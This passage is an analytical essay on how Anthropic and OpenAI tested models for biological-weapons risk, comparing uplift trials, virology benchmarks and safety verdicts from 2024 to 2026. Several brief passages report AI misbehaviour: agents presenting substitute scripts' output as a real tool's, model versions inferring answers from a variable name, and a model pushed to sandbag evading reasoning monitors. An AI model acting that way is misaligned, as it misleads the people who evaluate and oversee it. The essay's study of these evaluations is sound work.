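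Most of this uncertainty comes from the control group, which worked without a model. If one of its nine participants had scored 22.5 percentage points lower, the control average would have dropped to 22.5% and Opus 4's uplift would have been 2.8×, even with the Opus 4 group's scores unchanged.

A direct comparison of the two Claude groups avoids this problem. Their scores were 21 points apart, which is 3.7 standard errors if "±" is the standard deviation and 2.4 if it describes a confidence interval. The trial is therefore better evidence that Opus 4 helped more than Sonnet 4 than that either model was above or below 2.8×. Some of the gap may be because Anthropic used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which it thought was probably less capable than the released one.

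### The size of the jump depends on the rubric

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had run the trial twice, giving people 12 hours over two days. Participants from Sepal averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it. Anthropic employees averaged 27% and 57%, and one of them scored 91%. Uplift was about 2.1× in both trials.

Deloitte later updated its rubric, which lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift from 2.1× to 1.53×. The increase from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 is about 20% using the figures Anthropic first published, but 65% using the re-graded figure. Sonnet 4's 1.70× is lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's original score but higher than its re-graded one.

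The re-graded figure is the right one to compare because it puts all three models on the same rubric. But Anthropic recruited participants from different pools for the trials, and it mentions research tools for the Claude 4 models that it doesn't mention for the earlier trial. The 65% may therefore partly reflect the tools or differences between the participants.

The re-graded scores also show that Anthropic's Sonnet models improved slowly. In February, Anthropic had found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed about as well in the trial as its predecessor, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Sonnet 4, the score then rose only from 1.53× to 1.70×. The big increase appeared in the Opus line, Anthropic's most capable at the time. Anthropic had not released a new Opus model since Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. If it had released one in late 2024, that model might have scored somewhere in between, and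 the public would then have seen two smaller increases.

### The rest of the tests

Anthropic ran several other tests on the Claude 4 models, and their results moved in different directions.

| Test | Anthropic's lines | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition trial, uplift | 2.8× and 5× | 1.53× (re-graded) | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | 0.50 and 0.80 | Slightly below Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
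| Long-form virology, task 2 | 0.50 and 0.80 | Slightly below Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.720 |
| Weapons knowledge, questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Creative biology | No clear line | 0.41 ± 0.10 | 0.37 ± 0.08 | 0.45 ± 0.08 |

In the long-form virology tasks, the model works alone, with software tools, through the steps of acquiring a pathogen. It must design the workflow and write laboratory protocols, and it succeeds only if it gets every subtask right. Both scores count the model's best result in five attempts. A score below 0.50 rules out ASL-3 capability, a score above 0.80 counts toward ruling it in, and anything between is the middle zone. On task 1, Anthropic traced the gains mainly to the genetic sequence design part.

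Opus 4 scored above the rule-in line on task 1. Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both tasks, so neither score was low enough to rule out the capability. By these lines alone, Opus 4 could arguably have received a "has crossed" and Sonnet 4 a "cannot rule out". Anthropic gave Opus 4 a "cannot rule out" and Sonnet 4 a "no", noting that Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-in line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also received a "no" in February after scoring in the middle zone, with 69.7% on an earlier version of the test, so a middle-zone score evidently wasn't enough to trigger the precaution.

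Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 69.7% in February isn't comparable with the May results, because Anthropic had since gone from one task to two and reported the scores in a different form. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% in May, so an outsider who plotted the published scores in order would see a decline. But Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4 did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The knowledge questions come from Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience, and outside experts grade the answers by hand. Opus 4 beat the human experts on 17 of 33 questions, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That decline means little, because Anthropic reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score as 17 in February and 18 by May, and it considers the grading unreliable.

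Scores on the creative biology test also stayed flat, with differences among the three models no larger than the margins Anthropic gives. SecureBio wrote the questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms, as a weak stand-in for the knowledge needed to design a new weapon. Taking the best of 30 attempts at each question raises Sonnet 4's score to 0.74 and Opus 4's to 0.81, but Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. Anthropic also declined to use the test as strong evidence of safety, citing a "frog-boiling effect".

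Some of the remaining tests no longer distinguished between the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already scored above the expert average on the VCT. In another test, models had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and also get past the screening that DNA suppliers use. Each model met only one of these two requirements.

The strongest evidence for a real step came from people who had spent time with the models. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned each one over three days. They found Sonnet 4 similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly below Opus 4, which they thought substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the acquisition pathway. Several outside testers also thought Opus 4 was qualitatively different from earlier models. These testers could notice things that a fixed set of questions would miss, such as whether a model keeps a long piece of work on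 track. But they gave Anthropic written assessments rather than scores, so nobody can compare the difference they saw with earlier differences. They also reported that both new models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

A different expert spent two days testing whether the models could help a specialist design something new, and found Opus 4 about as capable as a helpful-only version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So there is fairly good evidence of a jump in May 2025 for planning and long multi-step tasks, but no evidence of one for factual questions or for helping specialists.

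### Anthropic decided before it had the scores

As early as February, Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 protections. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to apply them to its next most advanced model whether or not the model turned out to need them. To test the new protections before Opus 4 came out, Anthropic and the security company HackerOne paid outsiders to look for ways around the ASL-3 classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

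Under that plan, Anthropic would probably have released Opus 4 under ASL-3 even if its uplift had been 1.70×. The date of the switch to ASL-3 mostly reflects when Anthropic had a new top model and working safeguards. The scores mattered more for Sonnet 4, which the plan didn't cover. It could have received the same protections if Anthropic had been unable to rule out the danger.

The activation was not arbitrary, because Anthropic based the plan on improvements it had already seen, and the Opus 4 results then confirmed its forecast.

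### What Epoch AI made of the tests

Soon after the activation, Ho and Berg reviewed how eight AI developers tested their models for biological risks. They concluded that the tests don't provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. But they still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the tests show that such help is plausible and aren't good enough to rule it out.

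Ho and Berg criticize Anthropic for not publishing the rubric for the acquisition trial, because without it readers can't know what a score of 25% or 63% consists of. They accept that a full rubric might help an attacker, but say that the range of possible scores wouldn't, and Anthropic left that out too. They also think developers have an incentive to test or report too little, since a bad result brings extra safeguards and friction, and they would trust outside testers more. Even so, they found Anthropic the most thorough of the eight developers, with ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They could find nothing published on the subject by four of the developers.

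They also noted that each developer's private tests usually cover only its own models. They considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but outsiders didn't know how it would do in Anthropic's acquisition trial. The trial therefore can't show whether the step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 was an advance for the whole industry or only brought Anthropic up to a level other companies had already reached.

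They also object that written tests leave out the physical side of the work. Skeptics of the danger argue that people learn laboratory skills by practice, and that a suitable laboratory is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. Ho and Berg think the skeptics may overstate the importance of hands-on skill. They also note that people who worry more about the danger could reply that many people already have access to a laboratory. To settle the matter, they suggest trials in real laboratories, perhaps every six months rather than for every model.

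Their defense of ASL-3 is a good argument for safeguards, but it would have applied nearly as well to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model had also passed some rule-out tests and scored in the middle zone on the virology task, and Anthropic's tests of it had the same gaps. If doubt about the tests is enough to justify a "yes", the date of the "yes" is weak evidence of when the models changed.

### Later models and the next threshold

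Anthropic gave Opus 4 its ASL-3 label provisionally, while still investigating whether the model needed it. More than a year later, Anthropic was still applying the safeguards without a finding on whether they were needed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, calls it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, the successor to the CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having passed because it is broadly more capable than earlier models that the company had "conservatively treated" that way. Anthropic adds that the exact answer matters less once the safeguards are in place, so it may discuss the question in less detail. That is sensible for a company deciding on safeguards, but it leaves observers with less information about growth above the threshold.

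When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the verdict that could still change was the one on the next threshold, CBRN-4, which covered substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons program. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model no longer lists the acquisition trial, so the series of scores that ran from 1.53× to 2.53× ended after the verdict on the lower threshold had changed. It instead reports a trial for CBRN-4, in which people with relevant PhDs wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus.

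Anthropic had pre-registered two signs of an important increase in capability: an uplift of more than 2× and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. Opus 4.5 came close to both thresholds.

| Model | Average score with the model | Control score implied by the uplift | Uplift | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.403 | 0.31 | 1.32× | 9.57 |
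| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 0.27 | 1.82× | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 0.34 | 1.97× | 5.8 |

If the experts with Opus 4.5 had scored about one percentage point higher on average, the uplift would have reached 2×. That might not have changed the verdict, because Anthropic regarded both thresholds as highly conservative, and even one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.5 had not crossed CBRN-4, but admitted that ruling it out was "less clear" than it would like, partly because the company had a limited understanding of how state programs work and what they would need.

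This trial covers both the activation of ASL-3 and the next six months, when the label stayed the same. Uplift rose from 1.32× to 1.82× at the activation and only slightly afterward. The scores themselves rose about 10 points at the activation and 17 afterward, and critical failures also fell more afterward. The two measures give different results because the control groups differed. The control group in the Opus 4 trial did worse than the others, which increased the uplift for Opus 4. In the Opus 4.5 trial, both groups had four days instead of two, which raised scores with and without the model. Anthropic was right to compare each model with its own control group, but an observer could use the same trial to argue that the biggest step came in May 2025 or that it came later.

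The long-form virology tasks are among the few tests Anthropic kept running. The scores for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable 2026 model, come from *Section 2* of an unofficial summary of its system card.

| Model | Virology task 1 | Virology task 2 | Verdict on the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.83 | 0.720 | CBRN-4 not reached |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.845 | 0.912 | CBRN-4 not reached |
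| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.81 | 0.94 | CB-2 not reached |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.802 | 0.872 | CB-2 not reached |

On task 1 all four models scored between 0.80 and 0.85, with no upward trend, and on task 2 most of the improvement came by November 2025. Anthropic built these tasks to decide about the lower threshold, and a test can stop distinguishing between models once they all do well on it. The scores therefore don't show that the models had stopped getting better at biology.

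A "no" means something different for each of Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview and Opus 5, because Anthropic moved from CBRN-4 to CB-2 and then reworded CB-2 in May. *CB Threat Models*, another page of the unofficial summary, gives the reasons for the verdict on Mythos Preview. The model tended to overcomplicate plans and was poor at telling workable approaches from unworkable ones. In a trial where people planned a catastrophic attack with its help, graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

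For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Both can be true because CB-2 now requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists, and significant help can fall short of that. Before May, CB-2's wording covered help to teams with expert backing, so the same assessment would have been harder to reconcile with a negative verdict.

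Opus 5 scored much higher than the 2025 Claude models on the DNA-screening test, but the verdict didn't change. No Claude model in 2025 could both design a viable construct and evade screening, while Opus 5 did both for 7 of 10 pathogens on at least one screening method. In 2025, Anthropic considered a model close to the test's threshold if it could evade one method and meet most of the criteria for assembly. By July 2026, the lowest level of concern required success with all 10 pathogens on at least one method, which Opus 5 didn't achieve. Anthropic cautions that parts of the grading vary and that it isn't confident the differences between models would carry over to real evasion attempts.

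Two newer tests, made with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, are relevant to novel weapons. In one, a model receives RNA sequences with measured scores for an undisclosed property, and has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score higher. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Opus 5's average score was higher than those of three-quarters of them on both parts. In the other test, the model predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus shell will assemble properly. Opus 5 did better from its own knowledge than a simple use of a specialized protein model, and matched or exceeded Mythos 5.

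Anthropic therefore couldn't use these scores to argue that Opus 5 had not reached CB-2. Instead, it argued that Mythos 5, which had not reached the threshold, was still the stronger model for this kind of work. Its main published example is a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that bind to one target and ignore a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice. On one attempt it dropped the requirement to ignore the similar protein and delivered 17 unranked designs, and on the other it delivered nothing and was silent for the last eight hours. Anthropic says that Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work.

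The experiment tests something that short, well-defined tasks leave out, and the failure is serious for anyone who wants to replace a specialist. But it consists of three runs with an early version of the model being judged. The argument is also uncertain because it relies on the verdict for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had just described as much less clear than earlier ones. Anthropic ran no trials with people and no expert red-teaming on Opus 5, on the grounds that the model didn't push the frontier beyond Mythos 5.

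A later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, also got a "no" on CB-2. Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that the model probably hadn't crossed the threshold, but they objected that the verdict relied heavily on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. They also thought the RNA test might understate the model's ability, because they estimated that the people who took it had two to ten times the model's resources. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological evidence, even though it had given outside testers a near-final version of the model to study other risks.

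## The scores behind OpenAI's first High designation in biology

OpenAI warned for almost five months that its models were close to the High threshold in biology before it treated one as having reached it. The first warning came on February 25, 2025, in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card*. Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that searches the web in many steps and writes up what it finds. OpenAI rated the model behind it Medium on the four-level scale it then used, because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It also thought its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, which would make them High, and expected them to reach that level "in the near future".

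In April, OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model. Deep research had run on an early version of it. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* repeats the finding about experts and the warning about novices almost word for word. But OpenAI had just revised its Preparedness Framework, which no longer had a Medium level, so it concluded only that o3 did not reach High. The label changed between February and April even though OpenAI's description of the danger stayed the same.

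OpenAI predicted in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 18, 2025) that upcoming models would reach High. ChatGPT agent followed a month later, and the *GPT-5* card then applied the same wording to OpenAI's next main model.

| Date in 2025 | Model | What OpenAI wrote about help for novices | Verdict in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 25 | Deep research | Models are "on the cusp" | Medium |
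| April | o3 and o4-mini | Models are "on the cusp" | Below High |
| June 18 | Upcoming models | Expected to reach High | o3 still below High |
| July 17 | ChatGPT agent | No "definitive evidence" | Treated as High |
| August | GPT-5's thinking model | No "definitive evidence" | Treated as High |

### Small gains that add up

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes ChatGPT agent as an incremental improvement over earlier models, which were already close to the High threshold. "Considered in isolation, each recent increase in capability may appear minor," OpenAI wrote, but it believed that several such increases could together take a model over the threshold. By OpenAI's account, then, the July verdict reflected an accumulation of small gains. Someone who saw only the headline of Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) would probably have imagined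 a more sudden change.

The argument is a good one for safeguards. A company that compares each model only with the one before it could approve small improvements forever and never notice that the latest model is far more dangerous than the first. It has to compare each model with a fixed level of danger instead.

However, the argument doesn't show why ChatGPT agent should be the first model treated as High. OpenAI had described its models as on the cusp since February, and it could have used the same reasoning in April to treat o3 as High. It could also have waited for GPT-5. If the gains were small and steady, the date of the verdict depended on how much doubt OpenAI was willing to accept.

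### ChatGPT agent and o3, test by test

ChatGPT agent belongs to the same model family as o3. It combines deep research's ability to investigate a question with a browser it can operate visually and a terminal for running code. The July card compares ChatGPT agent with o3 on most of its biology tests, often using helpful-only versions.

| Test | Comparison points | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | Average human: 40% | No higher than earlier models, all of which were above 40% |
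| ProtocolQA, 108 open-ended questions | Median expert: 42%; expert consensus: 54% | Highest of the models shown, but below 42% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80th-percentile expert: 63%; expert consensus: 80% | Between 63% and 80%, like the other models |
| VCT, 15 questions that o3 usually fails | o3: at most 3 correct in 10 runs on each question | None correct |
| World-Class Biology, 10 selected questions | o3: 1.5 correct on average | 4 correct |

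The virology troubleshooting questions describe an experiment that has gone wrong, sometimes with an image. Even GPT-4o, a much older model, scored above the human average, so by July 2025 beating that average couldn't distinguish the newest models from those OpenAI had long considered safe to release. OpenAI also ran long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Both models scored above 20% at every stage, but OpenAI had already said in April that this test was close to saturation, with little room left to show improvement.

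In ProtocolQA, the model has to find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure. OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs and laboratory experience answer the same questions. ChatGPT agent did better than the other models shown, so ProtocolQA shows the clearest gain among OpenAI's own tests.

But in April OpenAI had reported a score of 43% for a helpful-only o3 with web browsing, just above the median expert. By July, OpenAI had lowered that score after further decontamination, which removed more of the effect of answers or hints that the model could find online. The correction put ChatGPT agent ahead of o3. ChatGPT agent scored below 42%, so o3 would have led with its original score.

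The corrected comparison is presumably fairer. Still, the scores from each model's own launch card show a small decline between April and July, while the July card alone shows a rise. If the 108 questions are a sample of the many that OpenAI could have asked, a score around 42% has a standard error of almost five points, so a difference of one or two points can't establish which model is better.

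The tacit knowledge questions cover things that people usually learn from colleagues or by trying a procedure themselves. OpenAI created them with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and never published them, so leaked answers are less of a concern. None of the models beat the expert consensus, which OpenAI defines as the most common expert answer to each question, but all of them beat the 80th-percentile expert. A developer could therefore cite one baseline as reassurance or the other as a warning.

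In cybersecurity, too, ChatGPT agent scored about the same as o3, and there it stayed below High.

### What search and tools added

The best evidence that something had changed came from SecureBio. Eight members of its AI group tested a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent and found it better than o3 on tasks that benefit a lot from gathering and analyzing many sources, and roughly as good on other tasks. They thought this improvement gave it some qualitatively new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

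The World-Class Biology questions fit this account. Experienced biologists wrote the full test to measure expertise that few scientists have. SecureBio picked ten questions that depend on a thorough literature search, for example because the answer appears in only one publication. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly. A model with o3's average success rate of 15% on each question would get four or more right about 5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation for the difference.

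SecureBio also chose questions that o3 typically gets wrong. These questions can help show whether a new model can do anything o3 couldn't, but not how much better the new model is across the whole test. If SecureBio used the same runs to choose the questions and to calculate o3's average, o3 would look weaker than it is, because it would have missed some of the chosen questions only through bad luck.

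The VCT failures are similarly weak evidence about the model's ability. ChatGPT agent answered none of the 15 hard questions correctly, but a model with a 10% chance on each would miss all of them about a fifth of the time. The test could therefore have failed to detect a modest improvement over o3.

The agent did worse than o3 on two other SecureBio tests. SecureBio used only ten questions from each, and the product apparently changed during testing. The agent had been searching and running code in long sequences, but then started answering after a single step that usually took about 15 seconds.

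Two SecureBio virologists then spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from the agent. They found that it gave more accurate citations than earlier models and could combine background, experimental design and practical help in one exchange. On a task about obtaining a pathogen, it got past an error that usually stopped its predecessors, but succeeded only partly. Like o3 before it, the agent wrote substitute scripts when it couldn't install a biological design tool, and presented their output as the real tool's.

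These gains matter for the High threshold even though they came from searching rather than from a better understanding of biology. OpenAI had warned in February that a browsing model can look up answers to a test and get a score that overstates its ability to reason, which is a problem if the model finds the answer key. But the High threshold concerns how much a model helps people, and an attacker can use a procedure whether the model works it out or finds it in an obscure paper. OpenAI accordingly applied the July designation to "this launch", which includes the tools.

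However, deep research could already browse the web in February, and OpenAI had rated it Medium. To measure what the additional tools contributed, SecureBio would have had to compare ChatGPT agent with deep research as well as with o3.

OpenAI also asked seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity to use a helpful-only version for three to five hours each. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields, who already have laboratory experience and judgment. They were more doubtful that it could help less experienced people, such as undergraduates who know some biology. The model still gave wrong details that could delay even someone with moderate experience by months and cost thousands of dollars. The specialists were most worried about a resourceful novice who keeps trying.

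The High designation concerns novices, so these opinions support "cannot rule out" better than "has crossed". They also don't show how much of the danger was new, because the card doesn't report equivalent ratings for o3.

### Why o3 was not High

The week after the launch, an outside analyst who tracks how AI companies test for dangerous capabilities objected that if ChatGPT agent scored about the same as o3 on most tests, either both models should have been High or OpenAI needed to explain the difference. He agreed that the agent might be High, but thought OpenAI hadn't ruled out the same danger in earlier models. o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI had never explained why a model that good couldn't give novices meaningful help. He also found it unclear which test results would have worried the company.

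OpenAI wrote in the o3 card that the model could help experts reproduce a known threat, and that the added risk was limited because experts already know a great deal. But none of the card's biology tests measured how much o3 helped a novice. They compared its answers with those of experts, and a good score could mean help for experts, novices or both. In June, OpenAI conceded that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon, and said it was investing in laboratory trials with novices.

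The objection seems right. Both models were in the middle zone, but o3 got a flat "no" and ChatGPT agent a precautionary "yes". SecureBio's findings are a reason to worry more about the agent, but they don't justify confidence that o3 was safe.

OpenAI's safeguards may also have affected the timing. A High verdict in April would have required OpenAI to have the matching protections ready when o3 came out. By June, OpenAI had put early versions of its planned safeguards on many models, including o3, and used the experience to improve its monitoring and human review. OpenAI didn't cite this preparation as a reason for the July verdict, but it would have made a High verdict less disruptive, as Anthropic's preparations did for Claude Opus 4.

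### Still High, and still a precaution

More than a year later, OpenAI was still treating its best model as High without a firm finding that it was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, reports that Astra exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of four tests for High. OpenAI concludes that it should treat the model as High "precautionarily" and adds that further laboratory trials may change that conclusion.

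The 2026 card is more informative than the 2025 ones because it gives a threshold for each test. It also gives two scores because the tested model refuses some questions. The adjusted score counts every refusal as correct, which gives an upper bound on what the model could do.

| Test for High | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
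| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

By these thresholds, ChatGPT agent would have fallen short on both ProtocolQA and tacit knowledge in July 2025. The virology test isn't comparable, because OpenAI later changed it. The 2025 version had 350 questions with one right answer each, and the average human scored 40%. The 2026 version has 322 questions, each requiring a model to pick out every true statement and no false ones, and the average expert scores 22.1%. The July card did not include TroubleshootingBench, in which models look for errors in unpublished laboratory procedures.

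On ProtocolQA, where the questions stayed the same, Astra's unadjusted score is still just below the median expert's 42%. It can't be compared precisely with ChatGPT agent's score because of differences in browsing and refusals, but there is no sign of a large gain in 14 months.

The refusals matter most for the tacit knowledge test. It has 60 questions, so Astra answered 38 correctly and got credit for another 16 that it declined to answer fully. It passes the threshold only because of those 16. OpenAI noted that adjusted scores on some tests seem to show a very large jump, and attributed most of it to Astra's safety training, which makes it refuse more often than earlier models. A published score can therefore create a false jump, as a verdict can, if readers don't know how the developer calculated it.

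OpenAI provided a better estimate on October 30, when it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version for approved biology organizations that uses the same trained parameters as Astra but refuses fewer questions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it scored 78.3% on what appears to be the same test, or 85.0% with refusals counted as correct. The lower score is one question short of the 80% threshold. If the two versions know the same biology, the model's real ability is somewhere between those scores and could be above or below the threshold.

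The refusal settings alone moved the score by 15 points, more than many model upgrades would. The verdict was High in both cases, which was arguably more accurate than the change in score suggested, since the underlying model hadn't changed.

### The distance to Critical

OpenAI uses four tests of biological prediction to judge how close Astra is to Critical, the higher threshold, which covers help with novel threats. Where OpenAI tested both the ordinary model and a helpful-only one, the table shows the better score.

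| Test for Critical | Indicative threshold | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether variants of a harmless virus shell assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Predicting how mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Predicting which mammals' receptors let certain bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Predicting mutations in a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

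Astra fell short on all four. It came fairly close on the virus-shell test, which came from the same company that supplied one to Anthropic. A simple method using a freely available protein model scores 0.288 on that test, and Astra's score was about three-quarters of the way from there to the threshold. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done just as well, with 0.529. On the coronavirus test, Sol had scored 0.43, close to Astra's result. Only the human protein test showed a clear rise, from 0.30 for Sol to 0.40 for Astra, and even there the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35.

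These figures show that the unchanged label didn't conceal a large gain on these tests between Sol and Astra. They are less useful for judging how much more dangerous a model would have to be to become Critical. OpenAI set the thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, called the task difficult, and expects to revise them. It also didn't specify how many of the four a model would have to pass to become Critical.

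Two older tests for Critical show how a series of scores can stop being a reliable measure of capability. In one, the model had to find the single protein that binds to a target among five candidates, without being told that there was only one. Sol scored 7.6% and Astra 0.0%. Naming one candidate at random would be right 20% of the time, so the decline probably reflects how the models answered rather than what they knew. OpenAI also found that some intermediate versions had inferred the number of correct candidates from the name of a software variable. It retired that test and another on DNA design, on which Astra scored 11.3%, slightly below Sol's 13.7% and far below the 90% threshold.

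SecureBio's results for Astra were mixed too. Astra scored 57.8% on the VCT, the highest SecureBio had seen, but it roughly tied with Sol on a test about human pathogens and did worse on World-Class Biology, with 61.6% against Sol's 67.6%. OpenAI later corrected the 61.6% to 59.2%, as Infobae reported, because SecureBio had let Astra search the web during that test but had not let the comparison models do so. SecureBio excludes refused questions from its scores, whereas OpenAI counts them as correct, so refusals can affect two scores in the same card differently.

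As with ChatGPT agent and Claude Opus 4, scores changed little on short questions and rose more clearly on long tasks. When SecureBio asked the models to rebuild biological AI systems from published papers, a helpful-only Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that could generate workable protein designs within the limits of the task.

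In its next system card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, OpenAI again placed its new models at High in biology. The card has separate sections for the High and Critical biology tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that scores had fallen slightly on the tests for High and that there was a little net progress on those for Critical. He doubted that the models belonged at Critical but wasn't confident in ruling it out.

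Mowshowitz also worried about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. OpenAI had found that when it pushed the earlier Astra to do this, the model could evade the systems that monitor its reasoning. There is no evidence that any of these models sandbagged on the biology tests. If one did, its scores could stay flat while its abilities grew, and publishing the scores would not reveal that growth.

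## Benchmark scores across model generations, and why their shape depends on the scale

Checking whether dangerous capability jumped in mid-2025 requires a test given to models in the same form before and after the two verdicts. In biology, the VCT comes closest. SecureBio, Anthropic and OpenAI have all run it, and roughly comparable scores are available from October 2024 to September 2026.

### How the VCT works

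According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 troubleshooting questions for the VCT, based on their own laboratory experience. Other virologists reviewed each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio discarded the ones that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with images. SecureBio kept out the most hazardous material, so the test covers methods that researchers use every day and doesn't measure danger directly.

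In the hardest format, multiple-select, the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. On a question with six statements, someone who flipped a coin for each would get credit about once in 64 tries.

Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though SecureBio gave them only questions from their own specialties. SecureBio says this is because the answer key records a consensus among several virologists, which a single specialist often misses. A model that beats the experts is therefore better than most individual specialists at finding the agreed answer. SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which AI models consistently disagree with the key, so even a perfect model might score below 100%.

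OpenAI's o3, which beat 94% of the virologists, scored 43.8% on the whole test. An earlier model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, was the first to beat the median virologist. It came out in February 2024, 15 months before Anthropic activated ASL-3.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The table lists multiple-select scores on the original test, along with the two verdicts of 2025.

| Date | Model | VCT score | Tester |
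|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | 33.6% | SecureBio |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | SecureBio |
| April 2025 | o3 | 43.8% | SecureBio |
| May 2025: ASL-3 activated | Claude Opus 4 | Slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic |
| July 2025: first High in biology | ChatGPT agent | None of 15 hard questions | SecureBio |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.7% | Anthropic |
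| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.7% | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | OpenAI |

The Mythos Preview score comes from *Section 2*, the unofficial summary of that model's system card. OpenAI lists Astra's test as virology troubleshooting, but the test has the same format, number of questions and expert average as the VCT.

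Small differences between companies' scores mean little because testers used different methods. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave the model search tools on knowledge tests and reported the highest score from several versions. In May 2025, it had put ten worked examples in the prompt. The 0.6-point gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 could also easily be noise, because a score near 50% on 322 questions has a standard error of almost three points.

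The scores did not rise faster around either verdict, in May or July 2025. The best score in the table rose about 10 points in the six months before May. It then rose only four points between April and November, the period that includes both verdicts, and almost 10 points in the five months after that. The slower growth between April and November may be partly an artifact of comparing SecureBio's test of o3 with Anthropic's test of Opus 4.5.

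Claude's results suggest the same thing. Anthropic published the May 2025 scores only as a chart, but wrote that Opus 4 did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and that Sonnet 4 did worse. The two biggest gains between successive Claude models with published figures came later, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 (eight points) and from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview (nine points). Both gains partly reflect a move to a more capable line of models, and Anthropic's verdict stayed the same both times.

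Scores on the creative biology test follow a similar pattern. Opus 4 scored 0.45, and over the next nine months Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.488, Opus 4.5 0.524 and Opus 4.6 0.603. Biology PhDs scored 14% on a subset of the questions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in 2025 that leading models were approaching or exceeding expert performance on biology benchmarks.

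### A "saturated" test with room left at the top

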